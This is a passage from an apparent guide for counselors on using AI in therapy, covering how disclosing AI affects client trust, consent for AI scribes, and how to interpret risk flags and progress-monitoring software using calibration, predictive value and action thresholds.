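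Even a larger and cleaner version of this trial would not show what happens in a consulting room. Participants had only written contact, about once a week. Nobody recorded a conversation, and no participant sat with a therapist who had turned to a screen. Participants had no earlier relationship with the person giving feedback, whereas Quinn had two years of trust to lose. The advertisements mentioned AI, which may have put off the people most opposed to it.

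The participants had also agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. A participant who received AI feedback under a human name was therefore in a very different position from Keen, who had not agreed to be misled. The trial tested what happens when people who have accepted the possibility of AI are told that it is or isn't involved. Because it did not test concealment, the result is mildly reassuring only for counselors who ask clients before using AI.

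### How people rate clinicians who use AI

Experiments with larger samples have found that mentioning AI makes a less favorable impression, though they measured first impressions. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise identical ones did not mention AI. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

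| Rating | AI not mentioned | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Mentioning any of the three kinds of AI lowered every rating by a small but statistically significant amount, about a quarter of a point for trust. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds. In this experiment, even administrative AI made the doctor seem less trustworthy and less empathic, though counselors tend to regard paperwork as the harmless use.

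An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), varied the label on medical advice. People rated advice labeled "human + AI" as less empathic and less reliable than advice labeled "human", and no better than advice labeled "AI". But the label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

Other research suggests that the reaction depends on the stakes and on how well people know the clinician. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, participants read about physicians who did or did not use decision-support software. They considered the physicians who used it to be less competent and less honest in a high-risk case, but saw no difference in a low-risk case. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial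 intelligence*, most patients expected their opinion of their own physician to stay the same if the physician used AI. Some would see it as a sign that the physician was keeping up to date. Several based their trust on years of personal contact, which readers of an advertisement lack.

But patients' predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence, and heart patients may care less about who is listening than therapy clients do. Bates, Antor and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust AI*, asked 14 people aged 18 to 23 who had recently been in counseling about its use of AI. They generally accepted AI for scheduling and reminders, though some were wary of using it for notes and records. They expected counselors to tell them about any AI and ask for consent. One said she would stop seeing a counselor who used any AI in or around her sessions. The participants came from one Midwestern university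 and answered in writing, so the study can't show how common such views are, but it does show that no explanation would be good enough for some clients. A counselor who wants to keep those clients has to be willing to work without the tool.

None of these studies measured the alliance over the sessions after a counselor told an established client about AI. Until one does, a fair guess is that after an honest explanation, many clients will trust the counselor as much as before, some a little less, and a few much less.

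### Disclosure, silence and discovery

*The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports 13 experiments involving professors, supervisors, analysts, investment funds and others. People trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But they lost even more trust when a third party exposed the use. A counselor who says nothing about AI to protect a client's trust may therefore lose more of it if the client finds out from someone else.

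The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when researchers said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. So a counselor should not expect "I check everything it writes" to remove a client's doubts, although it is worth saying if it is true. According to the same article, the researchers do not know whether this loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more familiar.

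Staying silent about AI use is a poor way to keep a client's trust, although these results alone would favor silence whenever discovery is unlikely enough. Counseling may last for months or years, so the client has many chances to notice AI use on a shared screen or in a suspiciously polished message. Clients can also ask to read their records, and an AI-drafted note may contain phrases that neither person used. In addition, the experiments mostly concern people who have not confided in the person they are judging. A client who learns that a company's software processed her account of an assault has more reason to feel cheated than students who learn that AI graded their essays.

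A more basic objection to silence is that the client has an interest in deciding who hears what she says. A counselor who conceals a recording takes that decision away from her, even if she never finds out. Trust matters because it helps therapy work, but a counselor does not earn it by keeping the client ignorant.

The client needs to know when an AI tool receives information about her, when its output could affect her care, or when the counselor sends her text that an AI wrote. Keen's therapist may have revealed nothing about him to the AI, but he thought she had written the reply herself. Counselors don't have to tell clients about every use of AI, however. Looking up a drug's side effects with a chatbot is much like looking them up in a book, provided the counselor checks the answer.

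### A third party in the room

Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told NPR that clients who know something else is listening may change what they disclose. She called a system that stores their words "essentially a third party". A client deciding whether to mention an affair or a relapse considers who might learn of it, and with an AI scribe that includes a software company and anyone who breaks into its servers. Even systems that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, suffer breaches, as the medical ethicist Kellie Owens pointed out to NPR. Clients may also hold back because they believe someone could listen, even if nobody does.

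Little research has examined whether recording changes what clients say. Training programs have recorded sessions for decades, and many supervisors believe that it does little harm, but they can't hear what clients held back. A better test would randomly assign sessions to be recorded or not, then ask clients confidentially what they had left out. Clients might also respond differently to an AI scribe than to a training tape, because a counselor can tell them the name of the supervisor who keeps the tape.

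The opposite argument is that a counselor's note-taking already interferes with the conversation. Kym Tolson, a therapist who uses AI documentation, told NPR that she spends about two minutes per client on notes instead of 15 to 20. Saving time after the session doesn't by itself improve the session, but a counselor who doesn't have to type during it can look at the client.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Dubai in which eight psychiatrists interviewed trained actors, once with ordinary note-taking and once with an AI scribe. The actors reported more eye contact with the scribe. One actor, playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at her dress as part of the role. The psychiatrist using the scribe noticed almost at once, while those who were typing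 took longer. With the scribe, the psychiatrists felt freer to joke or to console someone in tears, although one noticed no change in their own empathy.

The evidence that the scribe improves attention is suggestive at best. The consultation with the scribe always came second, so the psychiatrists had already practiced. They were also using the scribe for the first time, and novelty may have added to their enthusiasm. More importantly for Cohen's objection, the actors had no secrets to protect, so they could judge whether the psychiatrist looked at them but not whether a frightened patient would have said less. The scribe was also compared with typing, and counselors who write only a few words during a session have less attention to regain.

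One psychiatrist also began to describe the patient's behavior aloud, saying "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the scribe would capture it. In therapy, a remark like that is an intervention. It could help a client notice her anxiety or make her feel watched, so a counselor should make it to help her, not to record her behavior.

Patients seem to see both benefits and drawbacks. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports a survey at an academic medical center before it introduced a scribe. Of 1,567 comments about possible benefits, 42 percent were about better human interaction. Of 1,330 comments about worries, 39 percent were about the accuracy of notes, 15 percent about privacy and security, and 13 percent about a dislike of being recorded. The respondents were medical patients imagining the tool, and the percentages count comments, not people.

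The two effects can occur together. A client may enjoy having the counselor's full attention and still leave out something she does not want recorded, so a warm, lively session does not show that the scribe has done no harm. It makes sense to ask the client after a few sessions whether she has avoided anything because of the scribe, and to switch it off for one session to compare.

### How to ask for consent

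In Bokhari and colleagues' simulation, only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked the patient for permission to record. Perhaps they would have been more careful with real patients, but it is easy to forget to ask when the software is already running. A consent form alone does not solve this. Owens told NPR that people scroll through consent forms without reading them or feel pressured to agree, and that any recording calls for a spoken conversation. Where the law requires written consent, the form should record that conversation.

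A counselor who doesn't know where a recording goes can't obtain informed consent to make it. The Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026) describes how the health system Kaiser Permanente uses a scribe called Abridge. Clinicians there must obtain patients' consent, but several said that the process didn't explain where the system stores recordings, for how long, or who has access, and that they had asked and got no proper answer. One social worker, who also sits on a union bargaining committee, said management told her that experts had vetted the technology and that it was not her job to worry about it. She also said that colleagues used the tool because they feared discipline over late notes. These are accusations from one side of a labor dispute, but counselors need to know where recordings go regardless of who is right about Kaiser.

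The steps below use an AI scribe as the example. The facts in the sample wording are invented, so a counselor has to replace them with those in the vendor's contract.

1. Explain the purpose, including the benefit to the counselor. A client may suspect a sales pitch if the tool is supposedly all for her. "I'd like to use a program that records our sessions and drafts my notes. It would save me time in the evenings, and I could write less while we talk."

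2. Say what data the tool collects and what happens to it. NPR cites a survey in which about 77 percent of Americans worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. Deleting the audio was not enough for Quinn, who realized that a summary would remain. "It records both our voices. The company deletes the recording once it has made a transcript, and deletes the transcript after 30 days. It doesn't use either to train its software. The note stays in your record."

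3. Say who will see the output. Clients may assume that notes remain private between them and the counselor. "I correct the draft before it goes into your record. Other clinicians here can open that record, and a court could order me to hand it over."

4. Say what the output may influence. One of the actors in Dubai had no objection to AI for documentation, but wanted to know how far a doctor relied on it for diagnosis or medication. "It only drafts the note. It can also suggest treatments, but I've switched that off."

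5. Make clear that the client can refuse without losing care. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* states that consent must be free of coercion and that clients can revoke it at any time. "If you'd rather not, I'll take notes by hand as I do now. Your appointments stay the same, and you don't have to give me a reason. If you say yes, you can still ask me to turn it off at any point."

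6. Give the client time to decide, and do not use the tool in the meantime. "You don't have to answer today. I won't record anything unless you tell me yes. Shall I ask you again next week?"

7. Ask again before the use changes. "If I ever want the program to do something else, such as rate how our sessions are going, I'll explain that and ask you first."

The fifth step is harder than it sounds because a client who wants to please the counselor may agree to a recording she dislikes, much as the anxious client went along with his thought diary. It helps to describe the alternative before asking, so that she knows what refusing would involve. A counselor also cannot reliably guess what a client will prefer. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, 49 percent of participants said they would choose feedback from a human, 13 percent preferred AI, and 37 percent had no preference.

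Quinn's therapist missed the sixth step, which is to treat "I'll think about it" or silence as a no for now. The best time to ask about an AI tool is near the end of a session, for use in a later one. The client then doesn't have to decide with a microphone on the table, during time she meant to spend on something else. If the counselor takes out a tablet for another purpose while the client is still deciding, it helps to say that it isn't recording.

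Progress monitoring needs a shorter explanation, ideally at the first appointment. The counselor in the opening case could have told his client: "Before each session I'll ask you to fill in a short questionnaire. Software compares your answers with those of people who started feeling about as bad as you do, and warns me if you're doing worse than expected. It can be wrong, so I'd talk with you before we changed anything. If you don't want the comparison, I can read your answers myself." She would then have known about the software well before the sixth session.

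The same questions apply to a general chatbot, but the counselor should ask them before typing in anything about the client. Removing the client's name may not be enough, because an unusual job and a family tragedy can identify someone in a small town. If the counselor uses a chatbot only for general materials, one sentence of disclosure is enough: "I sometimes use AI to draft worksheets, which I check, but I don't enter anything about you."

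A client's ability to consent can also fluctuate in acute psychosis, mania or severe depression, even within a consultation, as Bokhari and colleagues point out. An agreement from the first few minutes may no longer hold later, so the counselor may need to pause the recording and ask again, and should leave the scribe off if the client cannot follow the explanation. The counselor may also need to ask again when a session turns to an unexpected subject. A client who agreed to a recording of a conversation about work stress may not want one of her first account of childhood abuse, and the counselor can offer to turn it off before she has to ask. *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies*, a study in which clinicians who were also therapy clients discussed lie-detection software, a much more intrusive tool, recommends consent that the client can direct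 and change as therapy goes on. With a scribe, the counselor can simply let the client decide each week whether to switch it on.

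## Judging an output and choosing a response

After a client agrees to a tool, the counselor still has to decide what to do with its outputs. In the opening case, he has to estimate how likely his client is to get worse, given the flag, and how likely that would have to be for a particular response to do more good than harm. A well-tested tool can help a great deal with the first estimate, but it can't settle the second, because the harm and benefit depend on what he does next and what she cares about.

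### What the tool predicts, and for whom

Labels such as "at risk" can stand for very different events. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a Swedish model, developed with data from more than 6,000 patients in online therapy, that predicts whether a patient's symptoms will fall by half or drop below the clinical cut-off. A client who is unlikely to reach either target may still improve by 40 percent, so an unfavorable prediction does not mean that she will get worse. Some models hardly forecast anything. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, tested one that mainly estimates the current severity of a person's depression from five characteristics, such as neuroticism and emotional abuse in childhood. A counselor whose client has just filled in a depression questionnaire already has that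 information.

The counselor also needs to know what period a prediction covers. "Likely to deteriorate" could refer to the next two weeks or to the end of treatment, and only in the second case can the counselor comfortably wait for another questionnaire. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the development of 167 models and 29 tests of such models on new data. Of these 196 analyses, 10 percent gave no clear period, and 41 percent did not make clear at what point in care a clinician should use the model. A model that works at intake may mislead at the sixth session, when some of the clients who felt worst have already dropped out.

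Developers can easily overestimate a model's accuracy if they test it on the people whose data they used to build it. External validation is a better test because it uses different people, preferably from other clinics. Only 14 of the 167 models had undergone it. Results can also vary a good deal between settings. When Richter and colleagues tested their model on nine outside samples, the correlation between estimated and actual severity was .73 among inpatients at one hospital but .48 in a sample of the general population. A counselor in private practice should therefore look for results from outpatients before relying on a hospital's figures.

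A tool can also perform well overall but poorly for a smaller group. Suppose it detects 85 percent of deteriorations among most clients but only 40 percent in a group that accounts for a tenth of them. It would still detect about 80 percent overall. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared two existing models with the screening already in use. One model was much better than the screening at ranking patients by their risk of a suicide attempt, while the other was about as good. A counselor could not have predicted this difference just from knowing that both were suicide-risk models. The American Counseling Association warns that tools trained on unrepresentative data may miss a diagnosis or suggest a wrong one, so it is worth asking the vendor for separate results by age, sex, ethnicity and language. If the vendor has none, the counselor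 should assume that the tool's accuracy for a client from a small minority is unknown.

Even a good model can go wrong if the data about the client are missing or out of date. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that researchers had handled missing data badly in 66 percent of the analyses. Richter and colleagues filled each gap with the median from their original sample, a common practice in research. But this gives a client who skips the questions about childhood abuse a typical score on them, when she may have skipped them because her answer wasn't typical. A risk score may also draw on a medication list from last spring. The counselor can check for blanks and old dates in a minute or two, and this sometimes explains a surprising flag.

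### Whether a stated 30 percent happens 30 percent of the time

Some tools give a probability as well as a flag. The probability is well calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the clients given a 30 percent risk go on to have the event, and likewise for other percentages. A tool can be badly calibrated and still rank clients correctly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every prediction by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the usual measure of ranking doesn't change, but a man with a 40 percent risk of cancer is told that it is 4 percent and declines a biopsy.

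Less extreme cases occur in practice. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of heart disease that ranked two million patients by risk almost equally well. One was well calibrated and placed 110 of every 1,000 men above the usual 20 percent cut-off for treatment. The other overestimated risk and placed 206 above it, so doctors who followed it would have treated nearly twice as many men.

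Calibration often fails when a model is used where the event is less common, or when referrals and treatments change over the years. A model developed at a university hospital that sees the hardest cases will tend to overestimate risk in a community clinic. Models that are too complex for the available data give overly extreme predictions, too high for high-risk clients and too low for low-risk ones. In suicide research, developers may also duplicate cases with the event or drop cases without it, making the event look common to help the model learn about it. They did this for 41 of the models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, and adjusted the probabilities back to the real rate for only one.

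*Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* shows that a mental health tool can rank people by risk even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Its models ranked 1,468 college students reasonably well for both depression and anxiety, but the anxiety model's probabilities were less accurate than assigning every student the average rate of 5.4 percent. The paper therefore supports using the models to rank students, but not to tell an individual student her risk.

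A counselor working alone can't check calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the predicted event and 200 without it for a precise comparison across the whole range of predictions. A clinic can do a cruder check with fewer. If the software's probabilities for 300 clients average 20 percent, about 60 should get worse. If only 30 do, the probabilities are on average about twice as high as they should be. This check can mislead, since some clients may have stayed well because counselors responded to the flags.

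### How many flags are right

When a vendor claims that a tool is "80 percent accurate", it is tempting to conclude that a flagged client has an 80 percent chance of getting worse. The real figure could be 31 percent or 2 percent. Three measures help to explain why:

- Sensitivity is the share of clients with the problem whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of clients without the problem whom the tool leaves unflagged.
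- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged clients who really have, or go on to have, the problem.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from clients' outcomes, which nobody knows yet when a flag appears. A counselor responding to a flag needs the positive predictive value, the proportion of flags that are correct. This depends heavily on how common the problem is. The following example uses invented numbers for a tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, applied to 1,000 clients.

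| | 100 clients will deteriorate | 5 clients will have a rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 4 |
| False alarms | 180 | 199 |
| All flags | 260 | 203 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 2% |
| Missed cases among unflagged clients | 20 of 740 | 1 of 797 |

In the middle column, 900 clients will not deteriorate, and the tool wrongly flags a fifth of them. These 180 false alarms outnumber the 80 correct flags, even though the tool is right about four clients in five. When the event is rare, almost all flags are false alarms. A flag is still equally informative in both columns because it multiplies the odds of the event by four. This raises the probability from 10 to 31 percent in the middle column and from 0.5 to 2 percent in the other.

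The last row shows that the tool fails to flag 20 of the clients who will deteriorate, so the lack of a flag is no reason to ignore a client who looks worse every week.

All of this depends on where the developer or clinic sets the cut-off. In the external test of the student depression model, 10.1 percent of students had a positive depression-risk status. With a low cut-off, the model had a sensitivity of 79 percent and a specificity of 69 percent. It produced about 117 correct flags and 411 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 22 percent. With a higher cut-off, the positive predictive value rose to about 48 percent, but the model missed two thirds of the students at risk. The model and data were the same in both cases, so a counselor who sees only a red or green light can't tell which cut-off produced it.

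The choice of cut-off may also have little to do with the client. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that when choosing a cut-off, leaders of health systems consider how many patients their services can handle, as well as how accurate the flags are and how well the intervention works. A flag may then partly reflect how many outreach workers the clinic employs. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to built-in cut-offs on ethical grounds, because patients differ in how they regard false alarms and missed cases. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that two people just above and below a cut-off have almost the same risk, and that a well-calibrated probability lets the professional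 and patient decide for themselves whether the risk is high enough to act on. Counselors may therefore want to ask the vendor to show the probability behind each flag.

A flag with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, depending on what a response achieves when the flag is right and what its downsides are when the flag is wrong. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes this argument about suicide prediction, where positive predictive value is often very low. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, for example, fewer than 2 percent of the highest-risk group died by suicide within 180 days.

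### How likely is likely enough

Doctors already reason this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because waiting could kill the patient, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced this idea of a threshold to medicine in 1975, and it also applies to decisions such as whether to communicate a diagnosis or refer a patient.

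The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that a client will deteriorate. If the counselor responds, a client who would have got worse gains a benefit B, and a client who would have been fine suffers a harm H. Over many such clients, the average gain from responding is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is above zero when p is greater than

H / (H + B)

which is the action threshold. Wynants and colleagues work through a real case, surgery for a suspected ovarian tumor. They put the harm of an unneeded operation at 5, for the percentage of women who suffer severe complications, and the benefit of operating on a cancer at 80, for the fall in the percentage who die or become severely ill. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 percent, so surgery is worthwhile even though most women near that threshold do not have cancer.

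Nobody has measured comparable values for the depressed client, so these are invented. Suppose reaching a client who is about to get worse has a benefit of 10. Asking a client who was fine how things are going has a harm of 1, because it causes a little worry and takes up some of the session. Changing her treatment needlessly has a harm of 5, because it interrupts work that was helping. Asking is then justified when the chance of deterioration is above 1/11, or 9 percent, and changing treatment is justified when it is above 5/15, or 33 percent. If the flag means a 31 percent chance of deterioration, the counselor should ask the client how things are going but not yet change the treatment.

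The gap between 31 and 33 percent is far too small to rely on. If the benefit were 12 instead of 10, the threshold for a change would fall to 29 percent, and 31 percent would be enough to justify one. But the case for asking doesn't depend on such details, because 31 percent is more than three times the threshold of 9 percent. It makes sense to ask her and use her answers to help decide about the treatment.

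The simplest way to update the probability with her answers is to use odds. The flag gives odds of 80 to 180, or 4 to 9, that she will get worse. Suppose she says she has stopped seeing her friends and stayed home from work twice this week. If clients who later deteriorate say such things three times as often as those who don't, the odds triple to 12 to 9, which is a probability of 12 / 21, or 57 percent. That is well above the threshold for changing treatment. If her answers are reassuring instead and cut the original odds to a third, the probability drops to 13 percent. That is still slightly above her starting 10 percent, so her answers don't fully offset the flag.

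This calculation is valid only if the conversation adds new evidence. If she ticked "trouble sleeping nearly every day" on the questionnaire that produced the flag and then tells the counselor that she sleeps badly, he has heard the same fact twice, and the probability stays close to 31 percent. The missed workdays would count for more if the questionnaire didn't ask about them, though they may partly reflect the same low mood. Evidence from other sources, such as a change in attendance or an account from her husband if she agrees to involve him, is usually more independent. Even then, counselors have no published figure to show that a particular remark triples the odds, so the arithmetic is more useful for spotting double counting than for calculating exact probabilities.

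Pauker and Kassirer argued in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) that further testing makes sense only between two probabilities. Below the lower one, even a bad result would not justify treatment, and above the higher one, even a good result would not rule treatment out. With the invented numbers, a conversation that can at most triple the odds could bring a client up to 33 percent only if she started at 14 percent or more. One that can at most cut the odds to a third could bring her below 33 percent only if she started under 60 percent. The 9 percent threshold for asking is lower than 14 percent because it was calculated as if the conversation itself brought the full benefit of 10, which is generous unless talking about the problem already helps. At 31 percent, both calculations favor asking. Above 60 percent, the counselor wouldn't need another questionnaire before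 acting, but he would still need to talk with her because he needs her agreement to a change.

The benefit also depends on whether the response works, so even a correct warning is a weak reason to change methods when the counselor has nothing better to offer. Vickers and colleagues point out that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. If the counselor's alternative method would help so few deteriorating clients that its average benefit was 2.5, the threshold for switching would rise to 67 percent, and 57 percent would no longer be enough.

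Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) identify another possible error in *The threshold model revisited*. The classic formula suits an uncertain diagnosis, such as whether a lump is cancer. A progress flag instead forecasts the outcome that treatment should prevent, so that outcome can be counted twice, in the probability and again in the values. Their alternative divides the harm of treatment by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. If a new method would harm 5 percent of clients as badly as a deterioration would, and prevent a quarter of deteriorations, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 percent. The simpler formula gives the same result if the harm of the change is first subtracted from the benefit, since clients who would have got worse also bear that harm.

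The threshold also depends on how the client weighs the two harms. If she considers disrupted therapy twice as bad as a period of worse depression, her threshold doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The same 31 percent flag would then justify the new method for a client who weighs the two equally, but not for her.

### A ladder of responses

Few counselors will calculate a threshold before a session, and doing so with invented values would be of little use. But they can use the order the thresholds produce, in which more burdensome responses need better evidence. The table lists the possible responses from least to most burdensome.

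| Response | What the counselor does | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside | Carries on as planned | The tool predicts something irrelevant, lacks testing on comparable clients, or used wrong data |
| Look again | Reads the answers item by item, checks dates and blanks, rereads the notes | Almost any other surprising output, since the client bears no burden |
| Ask | Raises the concern with the client | A modest probability, if asking is unlikely to do much harm |
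| Adjust with the client's agreement | Changes the tasks, the frequency of sessions or the method | A higher probability, preferably with evidence from outside the tool |
| Act urgently | Checks the client's safety the same day and gets help if needed | A possible serious harm that could happen before the next session |

Some medical researchers decide in advance how high a predicted risk must be to justify each response. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* makes patients eligible for close monitoring at a 10 percent chance that ordinary drugs will fail, but requires a 50 percent chance for starting clozapine, a drug with rare but serious risks. The researchers chose these thresholds by judgment, but they did so before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick thresholds that would make the model look good.

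Urgent action comes last in the table because it can be very intrusive, but it doesn't always need the highest probability. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, cite an economic study of US primary care in which a safety plan with follow-up calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8 percent of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which is more expensive, required at least 1.7 percent. A 2 percent flag for a rare event, like the one in the worked example, could therefore justify a prompt phone call, but it would not justify sending the police to someone's home.

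How strongly a counselor should respond depends partly on how accurate the tool is for this client. A flag from a tool that has performed well with similar outpatients can justify a conversation by itself. A chatbot's theory about the case has no known accuracy, so it can only prompt the counselor to look again or to ask something he would have been willing to ask anyway. The American Counseling Association also points to a rule in its code that counselors should qualify any conclusions they draw from instruments of questionable validity. If a counselor relies on an untested score to write in the record that the client is "deteriorating," the next clinician may take it as fact.

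Independent confirmation is the most common reason to move from asking to adjusting. It has to come from information the tool did not use, and that information should be capable of contradicting the output as well as supporting it. A counselor who looks for signs of decline in the conversation will probably find some, since most depressed clients have had a bad day recently. It helps if he decides beforehand what answer would make him less worried.

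A counselor needs less certainty for a response he can undo than for one he can't. An extra questionnaire or a session moved forward by three days is easy to reverse, but a referral that ends the therapy is not. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Nearly 70 percent of the patients whom the model classified as high-risk survived, and the paper warns against using the model's cut-off to limit treatment. The same classification might still be a good reason to examine a patient again. In therapy, a counselor can often make an adjustment reversible by agreeing with the client to try it for three sessions and then compare the results.

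Waiting is also a possible response, but its risk depends on the client's situation. A counselor can wait a week for another questionnaire at little risk if a client's scores have drifted slightly upward over a month. But if the client recently said that her family would be better off without her, the counselor shouldn't wait for more data, whatever the software shows.

The counselor may do more or less in response to an output depending on what the client wants. A woman who lost her job during an earlier depression may want to act on a weak warning, while the client in the opening case may prefer to carry on as before. Either way, the counselor needs the client's agreement to adjust the treatment. Only an immediate danger can justify acting without it, and only within the law.

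### When the harm is to trust

The harm of asking, which was given an invented value of 1, is probably the harm counselors understand least. A question about the warning might frighten the client and make her feel that her counselor trusts a score more than he trusts her. No study measures this harm in the same units as the benefit of preventing a deterioration, so any number would look more precise than it is.

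The counselor doesn't need an exact number for the harm of asking. With a benefit of 10 and a probability of 31 percent, asking is worthwhile as long as its harm stays below 10 × 80 / 180, or 4.4. He only has to judge whether a worrying conversation would harm a client who was fine almost half as much as timely help would benefit one who wasn't. That seems unlikely for most clients who knew about the software from the start. With the 2 percent flag, the limit is 0.2, so even slight harm would outweigh a benefit of 10. Asking would then make sense only about something much more serious, where the benefit is far larger.

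Vickers and colleagues offer a more natural way to think about the trade-off. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10 percent, even without using the formula. A counselor can similarly ask how many clients he would be willing to worry needlessly to reach one who was getting worse. If he acts on a flag that is correct 31 percent of the time, he will needlessly worry about two clients for each one he reaches who is getting worse.

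The counselor can also try a range of values, as Wynants and colleagues recommend when harms are uncertain. If the harm of asking is between 0.5 and 4, the threshold for asking is between 5 and 29 percent, and 31 percent is above that range. If the harm of a needless change of treatment is between 3 and 10, the threshold for changing it is between 23 and 50 percent, and 31 percent falls within that range. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal for such cases in medical guidelines, in which doctors recommend treatment above the upper threshold and advise against it below the lower one. Between the two, the decision may depend on the patient's preferences. In the opening case, the counselor could decide by himself to ask, but the decision to change the treatment at 31 percent would be largely the client's.

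Silence can also damage trust if the client later learns of the warning. The simple formula ignores this because it assumes that silence does no harm to a client who was never going to deteriorate. The fuller version in Wynants and colleagues subtracts that harm from the harm of asking. If silence does such a client an average harm of 0.5, the net harm of asking falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold falls from 9 to about 5 percent.

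Some evidence from outside therapy bears on whether telling people a mental health result harms them. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a randomized trial in which some people received feedback on their results and others did not. After six months, depression had worsened in 4.1 percent of those given standard feedback, 5.1 percent of those given tailored feedback and 6.8 percent of those given none. After one month, however, it had worsened in 5.7 percent of the standard feedback group and 2.9 percent of the group without feedback. That difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a risk four times as high with standard feedback. The trial makes it less likely that feedback does great harm over several months, but leaves open whether badly worded feedback upsets some people at first. It also can't show what happens when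 the feedback comes from a counselor the client has confided in.

The method has limits that more accurate numbers would not remove. It treats each flag as a separate decision, but a client who shrugged off one false alarm may be angry at the third. Lost trust can also make the next output less accurate, because a client who dislikes being questioned about her scores may start choosing milder answers. Once the counselor has a warning, he can't ask her how she would feel about hearing of one, because the question would reveal the warning. He can ask at the first appointment, when the question is still hypothetical, and find out whether she would want to know at once or would lie awake worrying.

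Some obligations limit which responses the counselor may consider, and the action threshold helps him choose among those that remain. If he told his client that he would talk with her before changing anything, he shouldn't enter breaking that promise into the calculation as a harm of 5 that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

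## Acting on progress warnings and treatment recommendations

Progress warnings are probably the best-tested algorithmic advice in psychotherapy. They are part of routine outcome monitoring, in which clients regularly fill in questionnaires and the counselor sees the results during treatment. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath et al., 2023) cites more than 40 randomized trials of routine outcome monitoring. Many of these systems use ordinary statistics instead of machine learning, and some are decades old. Software that recommends treatments for individual clients is newer and has much less evidence behind it.

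### How software decides that a client is off track

One widely used system relies on the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which the psychologist Michael Lambert and his colleagues developed to track clients from session to session. It asks 45 questions about the past week and takes about five minutes. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. As Lambert explains in *Presidential address* (2007), the team sorted 11,492 former patients into 50 groups by their score at intake and calculated the usual course of improvement for each group. The software compares a new client's score with the curve for people who started at about the same level. The therapist gets a warning that the client is not on track if she is among the 15 percent who are furthest behind. The warning is yellow, or red if she is among the furthest 10 percent.

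A client can therefore get a warning without having become much worse. Suppose her OQ-45 score starts at 85 and similar clients have usually fallen to 74 by the sixth session, but she is at 90. The 5-point rise could easily be measurement error, since a score has to change by 14 points before anyone can be fairly sure the change is real. She gets the warning because she is 16 points above the usual score for similar clients at that session. Once the software has the starting score and the change so far, adding the client's diagnosis, age, sex or type of treatment improves the prediction very little.

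The Trier Treatment Navigator, developed at a university clinic in Germany, makes a more individual comparison. It searches the records of 1,234 former patients for those most similar to the new one, keeps only those who improved, and computes an expected course from their scores (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Why do patients go off track?*). The upper limit of a 90 percent confidence interval around this course is the "failure boundary". The patient answers 11 questions about depression and anxiety before every session, and from the sixth session on, the therapist gets a warning whenever the score is above the boundary.

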